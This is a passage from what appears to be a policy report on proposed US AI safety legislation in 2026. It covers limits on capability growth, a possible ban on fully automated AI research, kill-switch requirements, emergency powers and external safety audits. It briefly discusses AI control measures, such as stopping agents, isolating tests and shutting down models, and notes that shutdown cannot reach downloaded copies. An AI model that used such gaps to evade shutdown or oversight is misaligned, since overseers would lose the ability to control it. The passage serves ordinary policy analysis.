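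The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The revised FRONTIER Act is milder and adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. These provisions reflect fears about the near future. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, recently estimated that, on the current path, the chance of superintelligence within a year is about one in three. Use-based rules would do little to reduce this danger, because it would arise inside a laboratory before any customer was involved.

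Government standards will be hard to write without the hazard categories that *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* found missing. Evaluators could start with requirements that don't depend on those categories, such as protecting the weights, isolating tests and having a working way to stop an agent. A separate bill, described in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. This is practical for a hosted model, but developers couldn't do it to copies that other people had downloaded.

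*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties, due process and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency powers almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect 18 months after enactment. If it became law in March 2027, most of developers' duties would start in September 2028. The White House is moving sooner on one of these duties, as its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.
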